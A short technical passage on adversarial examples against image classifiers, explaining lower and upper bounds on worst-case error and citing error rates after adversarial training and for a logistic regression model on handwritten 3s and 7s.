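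An approximate attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss, whereas the enclosing ball gives an upper bound. The 17.9% error that Goodfellow and colleagues measured after adversarial training is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, since a better attack of the same size might have succeeded on more images. The network's average confidence on the attacked images it misclassified was still 81.4%. For the logistic regression model on 3s and 7s, the same method finds the worst attack exactly, so the model's 99% error is the worst case for changes of up to 0.25 per pixel.
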